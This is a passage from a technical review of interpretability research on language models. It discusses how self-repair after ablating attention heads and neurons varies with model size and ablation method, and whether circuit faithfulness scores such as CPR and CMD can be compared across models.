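The overshoot also depends on how the answer is measured. When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models. They also found that part of the decline after the peak comes from normalising each layer separately, so copy suppression can't cause all of it.

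The hypothesis also addresses only one of the two changes in the accounting. The 1B and 1.4B models overshoot, but in the matched test they released almost no suppression and repaired the damage through other attention heads. Even if the hypothesis is right about copy suppression, it doesn't explain why the response from those other heads collapsed between 1.4B and 2.8B.

### Other models and other kinds of damage

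All these results come from one task, IOI, with prompts built from 30 sentence templates, and from one trained model at each size. The task is also very easy for these models. Each ranks the correct name above the wrong one at least 99% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence about tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

Evidence from other families is mixed. Gupta and colleagues repeated parts of the study in OPT, a family of models from Meta. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, copy suppression recovered less of the loss as OPT models grew, and at 6.7B the copy-suppression heads made the loss slightly worse. But this measure leaves out the backup response. When the researchers ablated progressively more heads, both the 125M and the 6.7B OPT models still showed substantial repair, although the researchers had not matched the damage between models. They also observed repair in Llama 3.1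 8B, which shows that it exists in a newer model but not whether it changes with scale.

Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, gives a clearer contrast. Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit integers, so the heads still ran but worked less well. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. In Pythia the share varied at the sizes in between, and the deficits were not always equal.

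Pruning, which removes parts of a model entirely, gave less consistent results. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the attention heads in each Pythia model, sparing the copy-suppression heads. When the removed heads included many of the top retrieval heads, repair declined with model size but remained positive. When the heads were chosen at random, average repair was around zero, with no steady trend. Removing half of the heads also removes potential backups, so this test is very different from ablating a few heads. The decline with size is therefore best supported for targeted damage to the heads that retrieve the answer.

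### Large models can lose many layers

Other work seems to contradict this, because large models can do well on some benchmarks even after losing many of their layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected how well a transformer predicted text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted or swapped layers in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models retained 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Lad and colleagues suggest that the layers form parallel paths to the answer, and cite self-repair as support.

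The best-known result at larger sizes comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They deleted the block of layers across which the residual stream changed direction least, then usually fine-tuned the model briefly to compensate. Llama-2-70B kept its MMLU accuracy until between 40% and 50% of its 80 layers were gone, then fell to chance. Mistral 7B reached that point at about 35% and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 at 25%. Gromov and colleagues conclude that larger and deeper models are broadly more robust, although the Qwen models they tested failed at only 20%.

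Later studies mostly agree about the benchmarks. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B kept about 95% of its average performance after losing 20% of its layers and 91% after losing 30%. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3 models after removing structures smaller than whole layers. At 50% pruning, average accuracy fell by 5.6 points for the 32B model and 17.8 points for the 4B model. However, *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) finds that model family matters more than size for language models used to compare texts.

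How much of a model can be removed without harming it also depends on the task. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B got worse at grade-school mathematics as soon as they removed any layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it on the original model's answers. The pruned model recovered around 90% of its performance on multiple-choice and similar tests, but only 63% on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Deleting one layer near the middle sometimes disrupted sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6. What is removed matters even more at the level of neurons. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), disabling seven neurons caused Llama-3.3-70B to collapse.

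The newest work also casts doubt on whether layers are redundant in any absolute sense. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) finds that researchers remove different layers depending on whether they are trying to preserve general text prediction or performance on a task. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models and found that the best layers to remove also depend on what replaces them. Their "repair" is a linear map that the researcher fits and inserts in place of the missing layers, so it is not self-repair.

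### Why tolerance of layer removal is not self-repair

Tolerance measures how well a model performs after losing a part, whereas self-repair measures how much of that part's direct contribution the rest of the network restores. A model can tolerate the loss without any self-repair. Suppose each of a model's 80 layers contributes 0.05 logits to a score of 4.0. Deleting one lowers the score by 0.05, or about 1%, even if nothing compensates. In another model, a single head contributes 2.0 logits, and the rest of the network restores 1.4 of them when the head is ablated. That is 70% self-repair, but the score still falls by 0.6 logits, twelve times as much as in the first model.

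Benchmarks also miss losses that do not change the answer. Pythia-12B starts with a logit difference of about 4.3 on IOI, and the 0.58-logit loss in the matched test reduces it to about 3.7. The model would still choose the correct name almost every time, so its benchmark score would barely drop, even though two-thirds of the deficit went unrepaired.

Pruning researchers look for the layers that matter least, while Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that contributed most. The experiments also differ when pruning is followed by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights and self-repair has to happen while they stay fixed.

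One study suggests that a large model can tolerate losing a layer even when self-repair is weak. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much every later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, though the second-half layers were important for the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers make mostly independent adjustments to the answer. If so, the model tolerates losing a late layer because each one contributes only part of the answer, not because other layers compensate for the loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which similar layers reduce error by averaging, as happens when several estimates are combined.

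Similarity between layers, though, is weak evidence that they can replace one another. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show that the residual stream looks alike from layer to layer partly because each layer adds to what is already in it. Their measure of effective depth estimates how many distinct states the stream passes through. Even if all 80 layers of a model wrote completely unrelated information, its effective depth would be 2 × 80 / 81, or just under 2.

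The experiment on Llama 3.1 70B does not give a repair percentage either. Csordás and colleagues mostly used ten mathematics prompts and measured the size of each later layer's change, not whether the change favored the right answer. Small changes in dozens of later layers could still add up to noticeable repair.

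## The case that self-repair figures depend on the ablation used

Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the deficit in the Pythia comparison, but they still zero-ablated the heads, and zeroing may be a mild change for one head and an extreme one for another. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue that this problem affects self-repair research in general. The experimenter chooses the type of ablation, but its strength depends on the activations it replaces. A repair percentage therefore reflects the intervention as well as the model, and comparing two models' percentages is not safe unless both interventions are put on the same scale.

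### Ablation as a dose

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues propose requires pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single fact. Take a neuron with activation *a* on one prompt and *a′* on its partner. Let *m* be the midpoint between the two activations and Δ the difference *a′* − *a*. If an experimenter forces the activation to some value *v*, the dose is

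$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, and −1 replaces it with the neuron's activation on the partner prompt. A dose of 0 sets it to their midpoint, so it no longer carries information about which of the two prompts the model is reading.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so *m* is 4 and Δ is −2. If its average over the whole dataset is 4.2, mean ablation gives a dose of 2(4 − 4.2) / (−2) = 0.2, which is nearly neutral. Zero ablation gives 2(4 − 0) / (−2) = −4. Lower activation of this neuron indicates falsehood, so setting it to 0 produces a stronger sign of falsehood than the false statement does, instead of erasing the signal. On the false statement, where Δ is +2, zero ablation gives a dose of +4 and strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

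The dose also changes from pair to pair. If the activations on another pair are 4.6 and 4.4, mean ablation gives a dose of −3, because the same replacement value is far away compared with the small gap between the two activations. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude.

Resample ablation is even less predictable. When replacements are drawn from an equal mix of true and false statements, about half barely change the activation and the other half come close to a full swap. The dose is neutral on average but almost never in a single run. This could explain some of the variation between tokens that led Rushing and Nanda to call self-repair noisy, but it is hard to check because they drew their tokens from ordinary text, where a token has no contrasting partner from which to calculate a dose.

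### How fixed opposition can look like repair

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They prompted each model to classify a statement as true or false. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. They kept only pairs of statements in which the model classified both correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

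In each model they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that strongly support the right answer. Swapping in the core's activation from the partner prompt reduced the score by 53–57%. This figure also depends on the size of the change, because a full swap moves the core from +1 to −1, twice as far as removing its signal. In Llama, each further step lowers the score on true statements by a similar amount, so holding the core at the midpoint would probably lower the score only about half as much.

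They then measured how the contribution of each later component *r* changed with the dose. The contribution, *E<sub>r</sub>*, is how much the score falls when they replace *r*'s activation with its value on the partner prompt while keeping the core at the same dose. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that it roughly follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

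The constant own*<sub>r</sub>* is what *r* contributes at the neutral dose, and the slope *γ<sub>r</sub>* is how strongly the core's signal affects that contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay, since it passes the core's signal on. They call one with a negative slope a counterweight. Its contribution falls as the core's support for the answer increases.

A counterweight neuron in layer 31 of Mistral has a constant of about −0.4 and a slope of about −0.4. In the intact model it contributes −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8 logits, so it works against the right answer. It contributes −0.4 when the core is held at the midpoint (the neutral dose) and about 0 after a full swap. An experimenter would therefore record 0.4 logits of repair from this neuron with the midpoint ablation and 0.8 with the swap. In both cases the neuron applies the same fixed slope to a different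 input, and no backup mechanism has switched on.

Beyond a full swap, the neuron's contribution becomes positive, exceeding 1 logit at a dose of −3. By then the core strongly supports the wrong answer, so the neuron, which opposes the core, helps the right answer.

### Tests of the affine law

The components in these tests were directions in the residual stream, mostly those written by single MLP neurons. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose directions that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "fake" and "lie". Of the 81 directions that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

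Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicting the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama. This is good evidence against abrupt switching within that range of doses, since a component that switched on at some level of damage would show a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. The evidence that the relationship is a straight line is weaker. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, and the line needed one constant for true statements and another for false ones. With a single constant, its predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

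The slopes hardly depend on the choice of curve. Directions whose input weights match the core's output tend to have slopes of larger magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this match predicts a direction's effect in the intact model about as well, and it does not predict the slope's sign.

#### The IOI heads in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on a task, model and set of components they had not chosen. They used IOI prompts with the two names exchanged, and took two of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads as the core. Of the ten heads associated with the IOI circuit that come after that core, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

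Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last one, L11H10, had a curved response because it receives much of the name movers' signal through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, the curve became almost straight.

Copy suppression would predict the steep slope for L10H7. The other heads fit the idea of released opposition less well, because several are backup heads. A backup head that contributes 0.1 logits in the intact model and 0.3 at the neutral dose has a slope of −0.2, even though it never opposed the answer. The same negative slope can therefore come from a head that stops suppressing the right name or from one that copies it more, which McDougall and colleagues had shown to be different mechanisms. In the second case, the law still indicates that the backup response grows gradually.

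### Renormalisation at 4.5% and 30%

Ahmad and colleagues report that the final normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, while Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. These percentages measure different things, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

The 4.5% is a share of the change in a single neuron's contribution. If the final normalisation multiplies every contribution by a factor *g*, normalisation alone changes a contribution of *E* by (*g* − 1)*E*. Ahmad and colleagues calculated this share for one neuron each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The highest share was in Qwen at an extreme dose of −7, where *g* was 0.89 and the neuron had contributed −2.86 in the intact model. Normalisation accounts for (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.31 of the total rise of 6.94. At a dose of −1, no share was above 0.6%.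 In half of the cases they list, normalisation changed the contribution in the opposite direction from the response.

Rushing and Nanda's figure includes the combined effect of normalisation on all the other components, so even a 2% increase in every contribution can offset more than half of a head's direct effect. One of the three neurons contributed −1.42 on true statements, and the same 2% would change that by less than 0.03.

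The interventions also differ in that deleting a component's output tends to shrink the residual stream, while replacing it with another value does not necessarily do so. In Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew on true statements as the dose became more extreme. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not apply to deletion, so the earlier estimate still holds for ordinary ablations.

### Opposition in intact models

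If much of self-repair occurs because components that already opposed the correct token oppose it less after ablation, intact models should contain plenty of such opposition. The anti-erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda found in Pythia-160M are one example. The MLP layer containing these neurons almost always supported the correct token overall, so measuring only whole layers would have missed their opposition.

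Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which found that across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token added up to a median of seven times those supporting it. This suggests that opposition is widespread, but a median across models doesn't show whether it changes with model size. Opposing contributions also produce repair only if they weaken when the supporting ones do.

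In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence in neighbouring layers, whose outputs partly cancel, by varying how much of one layer's output reached the next. When they removed that output completely, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution instead of opposing it, especially early in the network. If the opposition were simply proportional to the layer's input, it would have fallen to zero without reversing. The reversal must therefore come from something else, either a constant contribution that the opposition had hidden or, as Patrawala and colleagues consider possible, a separate form of self-repair.

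*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) links part of this cancellation to damping, in which MLP layers shrink what is already in the residual stream. The effect it studies amounts to 10–47% of a direction per layer, and the damping is not specific to the preceding layer. If this is right, part of what looks like one layer correcting another is a general property of these MLP layers.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) does include a comparison by size. It examines how models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt, with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". In the main model, Qwen3-4B, about two dozen "brake" heads push against whichever label appeared most recently. Removing these heads nearly tripled the model's preference for the correct label but left the model biased towards the most recent label.

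Gao and Gao found the same head types in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in one family. They also used ordinary words as labels and reversed their meanings. As the models became better at following the reversed labels, the brakes acted more strongly on the words' usual meaning. Copy suppression on IOI weakens with size in Pythia, so opposition evidently does not follow the same trend on every task. But Gao and Gao did not measure how the brakes respond to different doses, so their results do not show whether self-repair grows with the opposition.

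### How far a percentage depends on the dose

Under the affine law, the repair percentage stays the same between doses of +1 and −1, because the deficit and the counterweight's response both grow in proportion to how far the core has moved. Suppose that moving the core to the midpoint removes 2.0 logits of direct contribution and a counterweight restores 0.4. A full swap then removes 4.0 logits and the counterweight restores 0.8. The repair is 20% of the deficit in both cases, although it has doubled in logits.

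Outside that range, the responses level off and the percentage starts to depend on the dose. When Ahmad and colleagues fully swapped Gemma's core, the score, summed over the true and false statements, fell by 5.1 logits, and the contribution of the strongest counterweight neuron rose by 3.2. Between doses of −3 and −7, the score fell by another 4.8, but the neuron's contribution rose by only 0.7. An experimenter using extreme doses would therefore conclude that this neuron compensates much less.

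Conventional ablations often fall outside the range. Mean ablation of L9H6 in GPT-2 Small gave 40% of pairs a dose below −1 or above +1, compared with 8% for L9H9, even though both heads are name movers in the same layer. If the share of pairs outside the range also varies between models, the average percentage of repair could differ between two models with identical slopes.

The same concern applies to the decline in Pythia, because zero ablation could have been a more extreme intervention in the larger models. There is some evidence against this, though. If the 12B model repaired little because its responses had levelled off, it should have repaired a larger share of a smaller deficit. Gupta and colleagues instead estimated that it repaired 24% of a 0.5-logit deficit and 32% of a 0.85-logit deficit. They used different prompts for each estimate and did not measure doses, so the comparison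 is not decisive, but differences in dose alone seem unlikely to explain the whole decline.

Fine-tuning may matter more than the dose. Ahmad and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their base models and found the same neurons responding in both. In the base version of Mistral, these neurons restored 24–25% of the lost score at every dose, compared with 8–11% in the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen, the figures were 22–27% and 9–10%. The responses were mostly larger after tuning, but the percentages were lower because the scores had grown much more. The Pythia models are base models, so their percentages might not apply to tuned models, even of the same size.

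#### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's average loss. This avoids much of the damage that zero ablation can do.

However, optimal ablation does not give every prompt the same dose. In the earlier example, suppose the best constant for the neuron is 4. This is neutral for the pair with activations of 5 and 3, but it gives a dose of −5 for the pair with 4.6 and 4.4. Optimal ablation gives researchers a consistent rule for choosing the replacement, but to get a consistent dose they have to choose a different value for each pair, as Ahmad and colleagues did.

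#### Switching outside the normal range

A nearly linear response to natural activations does not rule out a backup component that switches on under more extreme conditions. A neuron could show no response to the core at any dose from +1 to −1 and respond only when an ablation forces an activation that ordinary text never produces. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and acknowledge that their results do not exclude it. Zero ablation often pushes activations outside the normal range, so some of the published self-repair could work this way.

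*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) provides indirect evidence on where linear behaviour ends. Garg and Beck damaged words in prompts given to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and gradually shifted the internal state at the last token from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the damaged one. A linear estimate predicted the change in the output well for the first quarter of the shift. After the full shift, its error was about eight times as large on prompts the model got wrong as on those it still answered correctly. The experiment damaged the text rather than the model's components, but it suggests that in models larger than those Ahmad and colleagues tested, a linear description works for small disturbances and can fail for large ones.

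Another limitation is that Ahmad and colleagues selected directions for their readable effects on the vocabulary, so they might have missed a component that compensates by writing something less obvious. The split of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore describes the directions they selected, not the model as a whole. The experiments on the larger models also cover only one task and one token position.

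### Comparing slopes across model sizes

It would be better to compare slopes than percentages from uncontrolled ablations. Researchers could measure how strongly later components respond to the core at several model sizes in one family, using the same prompts and doses, and divide by the core's own effect. A steady fall in that ratio would mean that compensation really weakens with size. If the ratio stayed level while percentages from zero ablation fell, the ablation would be the likelier cause of the fall. No published study appears to have made this comparison. It can't be made from Ahmad and colleagues' results, because they tested GPT-2 Small on names and the larger models on true and false statements.

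The core can be hard to find in practice. One or two neurons were enough for the true-or-false task, but Gao and Gao found about ninety heads reading the labels in Qwen3-4B, and no head contributed more than 0.2 logits directly. A researcher who controlled only a few of them would leave most of the signal in place. In the models with a two-neuron core, Ahmad and colleagues also found that small doses to both neurons together produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to each alone. If a larger model spreads the same job across more components, changing a few at a time could make its self-repair look weaker than it is.

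## Whether faithfulness scores can be compared across models

Circuit faithfulness also depends on how researchers measure it, so a score of 90% can mean different things in two models. Suppose one model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 1.0 when everything is ablated, and its circuit alone produces 3.7. A second model has a logit difference of 0.60, which falls to 0.40, and its circuit produces 0.58. Both circuits score 90%, but the first is 0.3 logits short of its full model and the second is only 0.02 short. An error of 0.04 logits in measuring the second circuit would change its score by 20 percentage points.

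### One circuit under different ablations

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the model (whole heads, for example, or each head's query, key and value inputs)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
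- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a run on the ordinary prompt or restore a run on an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's original score of 87% came from mean-ablating nodes at chosen token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose to a median well above 100%. Yet the edge test matches Wang and colleagues' claim best, because they had specified their circuit by edges and positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered the score. Across combinations of these choices, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

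Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.1 / 2.25, or 93%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging percentages than Wang and colleagues had by dividing averages, and a few single prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

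The replacement value partly determines the task. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Under zero ablation, it also has to determine that the next token is a name, so it needs more components. Miller and colleagues showed the same dependence in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, and the circuit needed it under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, because the positions were the same in both prompts. Both circuits are correct, so a faithful circuit is only well defined once the ablation is fixed.

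*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives exact faithfulness scores for four IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues traced one by hand, and the other three come from ACDC, EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. The paper subtracts the fully ablated model's score, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original 87%.

| IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
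|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Of four circuits in one small model, the Edge Pruning circuit has the faithfulness score furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resample ablation. If the ablation method can change the ranking this much, we can learn little about the effect of model size by comparing a mean-ablation score from a small model with a resample-ablation score from a large one.

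### Models that barely beat the baseline

The usual faithfulness formula divides by the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one. On IOI this gap is large, but on harder questions it can be close to zero. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran into this problem when they looked for a separate circuit for each of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to MMLU questions.

The score was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The baseline was the model's score on an altered question, which is equivalent to full resample ablation. The table shows three of the marketing questions.

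| | Model, original question | Model, altered question | Circuit | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

In question 1, the model's two scores differ by only 0.12, and dividing by that difference turns a modest discrepancy into a score above 2. In question 2, the model did better on the altered question than on the original, so the denominator is negative. The circuit therefore scores above 1, even though it favoured the right answer less than the model did.

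Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative, normalised deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The three circuits then score 0, 0.68 and 0. One extreme question can no longer dominate an average, but the measure still divides by the same small gap and doesn't show whether a circuit overshot or fell short.

This could easily produce a false trend with model size. On a hard task, a small model may barely beat the baseline while a large one beats it by a wide margin. The large model's scores would then be steadier and perhaps closer to 1, even if its circuits were no better.

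A low score can also come from a poor search. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model's total, before its circuits beat randomly chosen edges. Wu and Barez used a method that samples many candidate circuits and keeps the best, and recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an average MMLU question with 1.3% of the edges. Someone using only EAP-IG might have concluded that the model has no compact circuits for such questions.

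### What a high score can miss

A circuit can be faithful on the prompts used to find it and fail on close variants. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of the edges. They tested each circuit on related variants and counted a failure if it fell short of that variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

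In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what a given box contained. In the Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

There is no clear pattern by model size. Each model had seven pairs of IOI variants, and the circuit for each variant also worked on the other in none of the pairs for GPT-2 Small, two for Qwen and one for Llama. Seven pairs are too few to establish a trend, but circuits tied to particular wordings are evidently not limited to small models.

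The same study shows that one faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama, a circuit from arithmetic prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the box prompts. A circuit from the box prompts scored 0.60 on those prompts and 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit of the same size from an equal mix of the two scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box prompts. Almost all of its edges were also in at least one of the single-task circuits. A large model that handled a set of prompts in two ways could therefore get the same score as a small model that handled them all in one way.

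#### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour ought to make the same mistakes as the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because mistakes are rare, the circuit's overall agreement would still be about 98.8%. The three automatically found circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes.

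One possible explanation is that mistakes are close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin. For the hand-found circuit, agreement on these matched correct answers fell only to 94.9%, so close calls explain little of the gap on IOI. They explain much more for Llama-3.1 8B on the harder half of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. A circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall, but with only 46.7% of the matched ones and 54.9% of the mistakes.

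To find out what the IOI circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues added heads at 63 positions. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. The published circuit had left out influences that hardly matter when the model succeeds. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", which affected the S-inhibition heads. Replacing that information with its value for "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes.

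Error rates usually differ between models, and this affects how much of each model's behaviour a faithfulness score covers. In the same study, Llama-3.1 8B got 21% of the harder ARC test questions wrong, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 46% wrong. If each circuit explained only its model's correct answers, Qwen's circuit would leave more than twice as many answers unexplained as Llama's.

### CPR and CMD

Studies also choose different circuit sizes, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues dealt with this in MIB by testing circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarising the whole curve. If *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion *k* of the edges, the two summaries are

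$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is ideal.

Overshooting, where a circuit's faithfulness is above 1, improves CPR but worsens CMD. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at nearly every size, and another's have 1.5. The first method has a CPR of about 0.9 and a CMD of about 0.1, while the second has a CPR of about 1.5 and a CMD of about 0.5. Even a CPR of 1 doesn't guarantee a good match, since it could be the average of circuits at 0.5 and circuits at 1.5. CPR is useful for finding components that help the model give the right answer, and CMD is useful for measuring whether a circuit behaves like the model.

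*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows how far CPR and CMD can diverge. The paper compares its own search method with Matryoshka Attribution on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the paper's method.

Both summaries also give most of their weight to very large circuits. The range from 20% to 100% of the edges accounts for 80% of the area, while the range below 1% accounts for only 1%. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a small circuit explains the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to average over sizes on a logarithmic scale and cap faithfulness at 1, which gives small circuits much more weight.

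#### Results up to 8 billion parameters

The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop ran an open competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the entries beside MIB's original methods. The table gives the scores for one version of EAP-IG, which has results for every model. In the multiple-choice task, the model answers a question about the colour of an object named in the prompt.

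| Model | IOI: CMD | IOI: CPR | Multiple choice: CMD | Multiple choice: CPR | ARC, easier half: CMD | ARC, easier half: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.03 | 1.85 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 1.16 | – | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 1.64 | 0.04 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.04 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has the best CMD on IOI and the worst on the other two tasks. CMD varies more by task than by model. Llama's ranges from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder half of ARC, while all four models score between 0.01 and 0.04 on IOI. Random edges give about 0.7 on every task, so the method clearly does better than chance in all four models.

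The CPR and CMD in the same row can't always describe the same circuits. Llama's CPR on IOI, which is an average faithfulness, is 2.08. The average distance from 1 for those circuits must therefore be at least 1.08, but the CMD reported is 0.01. A search for edges that help the answer can give a high CPR, and one that also keeps edges that hurt it can give a low CMD. Quoting both numbers for "the IOI circuit in Llama" would wrongly imply that one circuit has both scores.

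There is also less evidence for the larger models. Three teams submitted eight methods to the competition, and the three methods that combine existing ones have scores only for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Another entry did well on the multiple-choice task in Gemma, with a CMD of 0.07, but got 0.45 in Llama, where EAP-IG got 0.14. Search methods keep improving. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a newer one, RelP, has the lowest CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second lowest on the other two. A better score for a larger model in a later paper may therefore come from a better search method.

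### How self-repair distorts the search for circuits

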